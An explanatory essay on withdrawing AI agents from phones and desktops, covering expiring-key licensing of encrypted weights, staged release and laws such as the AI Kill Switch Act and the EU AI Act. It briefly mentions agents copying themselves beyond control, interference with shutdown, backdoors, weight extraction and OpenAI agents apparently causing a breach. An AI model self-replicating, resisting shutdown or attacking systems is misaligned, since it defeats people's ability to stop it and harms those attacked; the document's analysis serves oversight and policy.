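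Ord isn't sure the method will work as well for language models, whose answers are often harder to check than the result of a Go game. If it does, a task that at first requires a model in a data centre could later be done by one on a gaming graphics card and eventually by one on a phone, while models in data centres remain much better at the hardest tasks.

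## What would make withdrawal work for capable local agents, and does any law require it?

A company could build a local agent that stops working unless the company keeps renewing its permission to run. Such an agent would be much easier to withdraw than today's phone models, but nobody can build an open-weight agent this way. No current law appears to require this design. The European Union can order a company to recall a model, and the US bill that comes closest to requiring an off switch deals mainly with servers.

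### Closed agents and open-weight agents

If the forecasts are right, phones will be able to run an agent as good as GLM-5.2 by 2029. If Apple or Google ships such an agent with its operating system, the company controls the weights, the software that runs them, and the permissions the agent needs to send messages or make payments. The company can change any of these on a phone that accepts its updates, and it can design future phones to make the agent easier to stop.

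If the agent has open weights, its developer can't take back the copies people have downloaded. Apple could still keep the agent off most iPhones, because nearly every iPhone app needs its approval. It could reject apps that contain the agent and disable those it had already approved. But a determined attacker would probably use a desktop computer, where the owner can install almost anything.

The developer could instead publish encrypted weights and control the key. People could then no longer keep the model and run it as they liked, so it would not be open-weight.

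### How expiring keys would work

Streaming services already do something similar with downloaded films, which stay on the phone but won't play after the permission expires. The design for an agent would have six steps.

1. Encrypt the weights. The company scrambles the file with a secret key before distributing it. Anyone can copy the file, but it is useless without the key.

2. Identify the device. Modern phones have secure hardware, a protected chip or part of a chip that holds a private key of its own. Ordinary software on the phone can't read this key. The phone uses it to prove to the company's server that it is a genuine device running approved software.

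3. Issue a licence. The server sends the phone the key to the weights, locked so that only that phone's secure hardware can open it. The licence carries an expiry date and a digital signature, so nobody can change the date without detection.

4. Run the model. The secure hardware checks the licence, unlocks the key and decrypts the weights into memory that other software can't read. It needs a clock of its own, or the owner could keep an old licence alive by setting the phone's date back.

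5. Renew the licence. The phone contacts the server regularly and receives a new licence.

6. Withdraw the model. The server stops issuing licences and tells phones to discard the ones they have when they next check in. A phone that is offline can run the agent until its licence expires.

The company has to choose how often phones check in and how long a licence lasts. If phones check in daily and licences last seven days, a withdrawn model stops working within a day on phones that are online and within a week on all others. An ordinary update that reaches 95 percent of devices in a month leaves millions of working copies that expiring licences would stop, many of them on machines that are rarely online.

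Shorter licences would stop offline copies faster, but they would make the agent less dependable. With one-hour licences, a phone would lose its agent on a long flight, and a brief fault in the company's servers would disable all of its agents worldwide. With seven-day licences and daily check-ins, the servers could be down for six days before any phone that had been checking in lost its agent.

The main weakness is that a phone has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the weights are the same on every phone. Anyone who extracts the decrypted weights from one phone can share them with others, and they will run without a licence. Pirates regularly copy films from streaming services despite similar protection. In their review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found many demonstrated ways around the protections on existing on-device models.

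Protecting an agent is also harder than protecting a film. The secure memory would have to hold gigabytes of weights, and the processor would have to read them at full speed for every token. Apple and Google design their own phone chips, so they could probably build this. Building it for Chrome would be harder because Chrome runs on laptops from many manufacturers.

Expiring keys would therefore work very well against a fault that every copy shares, since most owners have no reason to break into their own phones. They would work less well against determined attackers, who could keep using the model by defeating the secure hardware or finding weights someone else had extracted, though that is more than they have to do today.

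An agent able to copy itself to machines outside the company's control would defeat both expiring keys and deletion by update.

### Comparison with deletion by update

| | Deletion by update | Expiring keys |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that are online | Stop when they install the update | Stop at the next check-in |
| Phones that stay offline | Keep running the agent | Stop when the licence expires |
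| Use without a connection | Unlimited | Limited to the length of the licence |
| What the company learns | Which phones fetched the update | Which phones have the agent and when they check in |
| If the company's servers fail | The agent keeps running | The agent stops when the licence expires |

A check-in can leave out what the owner has asked the agent to do, but it would still reveal that the phone has the agent, when the phone is online and, from its internet address, roughly where it is. The company could avoid learning most of this by using anonymous tokens and an outside relay, as Apple does in Private Cloud Compute. But it then couldn't recognise a suspected attacker's phone, so it could only withdraw the agent from everyone at once.

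Expiring keys also make the power to withdraw easier to abuse. A company only has to refuse the next licence to stop an agent, whereas deleting a model requires an update that outside researchers can examine. The company could refuse a licence to one journalist or one region without leaving much trace, and a government could order it to. If people came to rely on agents for their work and money, losing one might be as serious as losing a bank account. An intruder who took over the licence servers could switch off every agent at once, much as a hijacked update system could damage every phone.

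Anonymous check-ins would reduce the danger of abuse, because a company that can't tell phones apart can't refuse a licence to a particular person. The company also couldn't cut off individual criminals, but that seems acceptable if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, since withdrawal helps most when every copy has the same fault and the company doesn't need to single anyone out. As a further safeguard, the company could record every withdrawal in a public log that it can't secretly alter, like the one Apple keeps for its server software.

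### Testing and staged release

Neither method recovers weights that someone has extracted or that a developer has published, so much of the protection has to come before release. The developer of an open-weight model should test how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it, as OpenAI did when it retrained gpt-oss to be more dangerous. A closed phone agent needs the same test if people are likely to extract its weights. Both should be tested with the tools they would use in practice, because an agent with a browser and a command line can do things that the model alone can't.

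Testing finds only what testers look for, and users may discover abilities that the developer never thought to measure.

With a staged release, a company can learn from a small group of users before everyone has the model. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early language model, by publishing the smallest of four versions in February 2019 and the largest that November, which gave it time to look for misuse. A platform owner could run a new agent only on its servers at first, then put it on 1 percent of phones, then on the rest.

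If Google tried an agent on 1 percent of 140 million devices, 1.4 million would have it. A fault that occurred once a day per million devices would occur about ten times in a week, often enough for Google to notice if the devices reported it. A backdoor would not appear if nobody used its trigger, and an attacker would not report that the agent had helped him.

The server stage is the most useful for reducing catastrophic risk, because the company can still switch off every copy while it learns what the agent can do. But the company has to collect enough information during that stage, which is difficult if it has promised not to read requests.

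### Using the time before abilities spread

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues, in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), that governments can't limit a dangerous AI ability to a few developers for long. The first developer to reach it may have to spend a great deal of money, but the cost then falls until many others can afford it. She calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and proposes using it to prepare before the ability becomes common. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread.

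General test scores suggest that a frontier ability takes about 6 to 12 months, or slightly more, to reach a single gaming graphics card, and 19 to 29 months to reach a phone.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. It divides adaptation into measures that avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. If a local agent were used to attack a hospital, for example, police could deter the attacker, the hospital could disconnect its medical equipment from the internet, and backups and paper records could keep the wards running if the attack succeeded.

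These measures work against any model, including an open-weight one, without anyone having to find the copies. Bernardi and colleagues add that restricting AI systems becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that restrictions also block beneficial uses.

A one-year buffer is too short for some defences. A software company can fix a serious flaw in days, but a hospital may go on using a scanner for ten years even though nobody can update it. Defences against a new pathogen, such as vaccines and better ventilation, may take longer still and cost far more than the attack. The buffer is also wasted if the developer doesn't tell defenders what its model can do.

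Being able to withdraw an agent could preserve some of the time defenders have to prepare before open-weight models match it. Suppose a company puts an agent on phones a year before any open-weight model can match it, then discovers that the agent is dangerous. If the company can stop nearly every copy within a week, and nobody has extracted the weights, defenders regain most of that year. A simpler way to preserve this time is to keep the agent on servers until the defences are ready.

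### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Lieu and Moran introduced in July 2026, would require some companies to maintain an off switch that can stop inference (running a model to produce answers). If the bill covered an agent on people's phones, the company would have to be able to stop copies on devices it doesn't own. Expiring keys would be one way to do that.

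The bill probably doesn't cover today's phone models, because a company and its technology have to pass several tests.

The first test is whether the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 2.7 × 10^23 operations. If a data-centre chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, that training costs about $470,000, less than 0.5% of the threshold. The number of tokens and the price are assumptions, but no reasonable figures would bring the cost up to $100 million.

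A phone agent might also pass this test if it ran a small model on the phone and sent its hardest tasks to a large server model. The bill covers AI "systems", which include software that operates autonomously by using AI, so such an agent could count as one system, with the cost of the large model included.

The company must also operate the technology and offer it to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. Apple fits part of this description because it lets app developers use its on-device model through a programming interface. It is less clear whether Apple or the phone's owner "operates" the copy on the phone.

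Finally, the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A model that comes free with a phone could fall below this threshold even if a billion people had it.

The bill has no specific rule for copies on users' devices. It directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary must consider, among other factors, how companies make the weights available. The bill doesn't specify whether wide distribution is a reason to include a model or to leave it out, so a future rule could do either.

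Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them a difficult problem because people can change the models after release, so the government can't work with the developer to fix them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). His office didn't rule out including them in an "alert system" later. However, the bill doesn't explicitly exempt them. A company that earned enough by running its own open-weight model as a service would apparently have to be able to stop the copies on its servers, but it couldn't stop copies that other people had downloaded.

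The Secretary could order a company to act after a "covered incident", such as interference with a shutdown, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage. These figures are well below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. Each company would have to carry out the order itself; as Anadolu Agency points out, the government would not operate a switch.

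A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The bill has no provision for appeals by users, who would only receive notice, where practicable. If the bill came to cover phone agents, people could lose an agent they depended on, with no process for getting it back.

The bill's sponsors have a reasonable case for a dedicated law. Congressman Ted Lieu considers it awkward that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

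Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, writes in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that it is "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately to stop an intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. The Hugging Face breach supports his first point. OpenAI took a week after the attack to discover that its own agents were probably responsible, and the government can't issue an order until someone knows whom to send it to. An order could still stop a continuing attack, or a fault that does its damage slowly.

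The bill, H.R. 9917, might not have covered that breach, because it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it.

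### The European Union's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the broadest power that could apply to AI models on phones. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

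This power probably extends to small models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, with some exceptions for narrow models. Training the 3-billion-parameter model in the example above took 2.7 times that many operations.

The Act's stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The threshold is 37 times the computation used to train the 3-billion-parameter model. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 36 trillion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, about two-thirds of the threshold, so a heavily trained model for a gaming graphics card could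 cross it.

The Commission can also place a model in the stricter group even when its training falls below the threshold. The criteria include the model's abilities and how many people and businesses use it. An agent on hundreds of millions of phones could qualify because of its reach.

Under the Act, withdrawing an AI system means preventing further supply, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Act defines these terms for AI systems but not for models, so it is uncertain exactly what a company would have to do about weights already on a phone. The Act also does not require a company to build in a means of recall beforehand. Google could respond to an order by deleting Gemini Nano through Chrome, but the developer of an open-weight model could only take down its own download page.

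### California and New York

California's SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown capability. Large developers must publish how they identify and respond to serious safety incidents, and can choose to include withdrawal in that response. They must also describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, which presumably excludes weights already on people's phones. According to AGORA, developers don't have to report incidents involving models below the law's 10^26-operation threshold, although the state encourages them to.

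The law counts the computing used in a model's original training and in any later changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", but it doesn't mention distillation. If a company cut parts out of a frontier model to fit it on a phone, the computing used to train the original would probably count, and the phone model could itself be a frontier model in law. If the company instead used distillation, training a new small model on the frontier model's answers, the larger model's training probably wouldn't count. Two phone models with the same abilities could therefore have different legal status. Apple hasn't disclosed how much computing went into the foundation that its phone and server models share.

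The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, initially covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. At the prices assumed above, $5 million buys about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the act would have covered the example 30-billion-parameter desktop model, if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model, but not the 3-billion-parameter phone model. The act also forbade large developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

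Neither provision is in the amended act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had objected to the original's duties as broad and not specific enough, and that the changes aligned the act with California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical, apart from a few qualifiers such as a required connection to New York.

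The amended act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the act now identifies large developers by their revenue instead of their spending on computing. Apple and Google easily exceed the revenue threshold of $500 million a year, but their phone models still fall far below 10^26 operations.

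California came closer to requiring an off switch in 2024 with SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." This duty covered copies and modified versions only if the developer controlled them, so it left out open-weight copies on other people's machines. A closed model on an iPhone would have been a harder case, because Apple doesn't possess the phone but can change or remove the model by update, which a court might have regarded as control.

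An early version of SB 1047 could also have covered small models. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, that version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. The legislature later dropped the performance test. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

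### The case for and against compute thresholds

Most of these laws and bills cover models based on the computing needed to train them. The table compares their thresholds with the two example models. It converts dollar thresholds at the prices assumed above.

| Model or legal test | Training operations |
|---|---|
| Phone model, 3 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| RAISE Act as first passed, distilled models | about 3 × 10^24 |
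| Desktop model, 30 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 6.5 × 10^24 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | about 6 × 10^25 |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 10^26 |

A compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer can calculate how much compute a model will use before training begins and know which rules will apply. An auditor can check that figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. The threshold also spares small companies and university researchers the cost of complying. A test of dangerous abilities would be closer to the concern, but the result depends on who runs it and how hard they try, and nobody can run it until the model exists.

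Because the largest developers usually reach a new ability first, a law that makes them report what they find can also warn everyone else.

Thresholds are much worse at identifying later models with the same ability. If training efficiency triples each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, close to the amount used to train the example phone model. Distillation could shorten that time. A later model could then run on millions of phones and be exempt from the law that would cover the first model with the same ability.

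Legislators could lower the threshold as training became more efficient, but the law would then cover more and more small developers, and some current proposals lean toward raising the threshold instead. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also starts at 10^26 operations. It requires a Commerce Department official to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, accounting for efficiency gains. But the official may only raise it, so Congress would have to change the law if small models became dangerous. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, but the review is meant to keep it focused on frontier models.

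A compute threshold therefore suits a duty to test and report better than a duty to be able to withdraw a model from people's devices. For the second duty, a better starting point would be the number of devices, combined with what the agent can do on them. A model trained with little compute that can send payments from 100 million phones could do great harm if every copy had the same fault, and the law could reasonably require its maker to show that it can stop them. EU law already allows the Commission to consider a model's reach. A test based on reach would miss a powerful open-weight model that only a few thousand people had downloaded, but its maker couldn't withdraw that model anyway.
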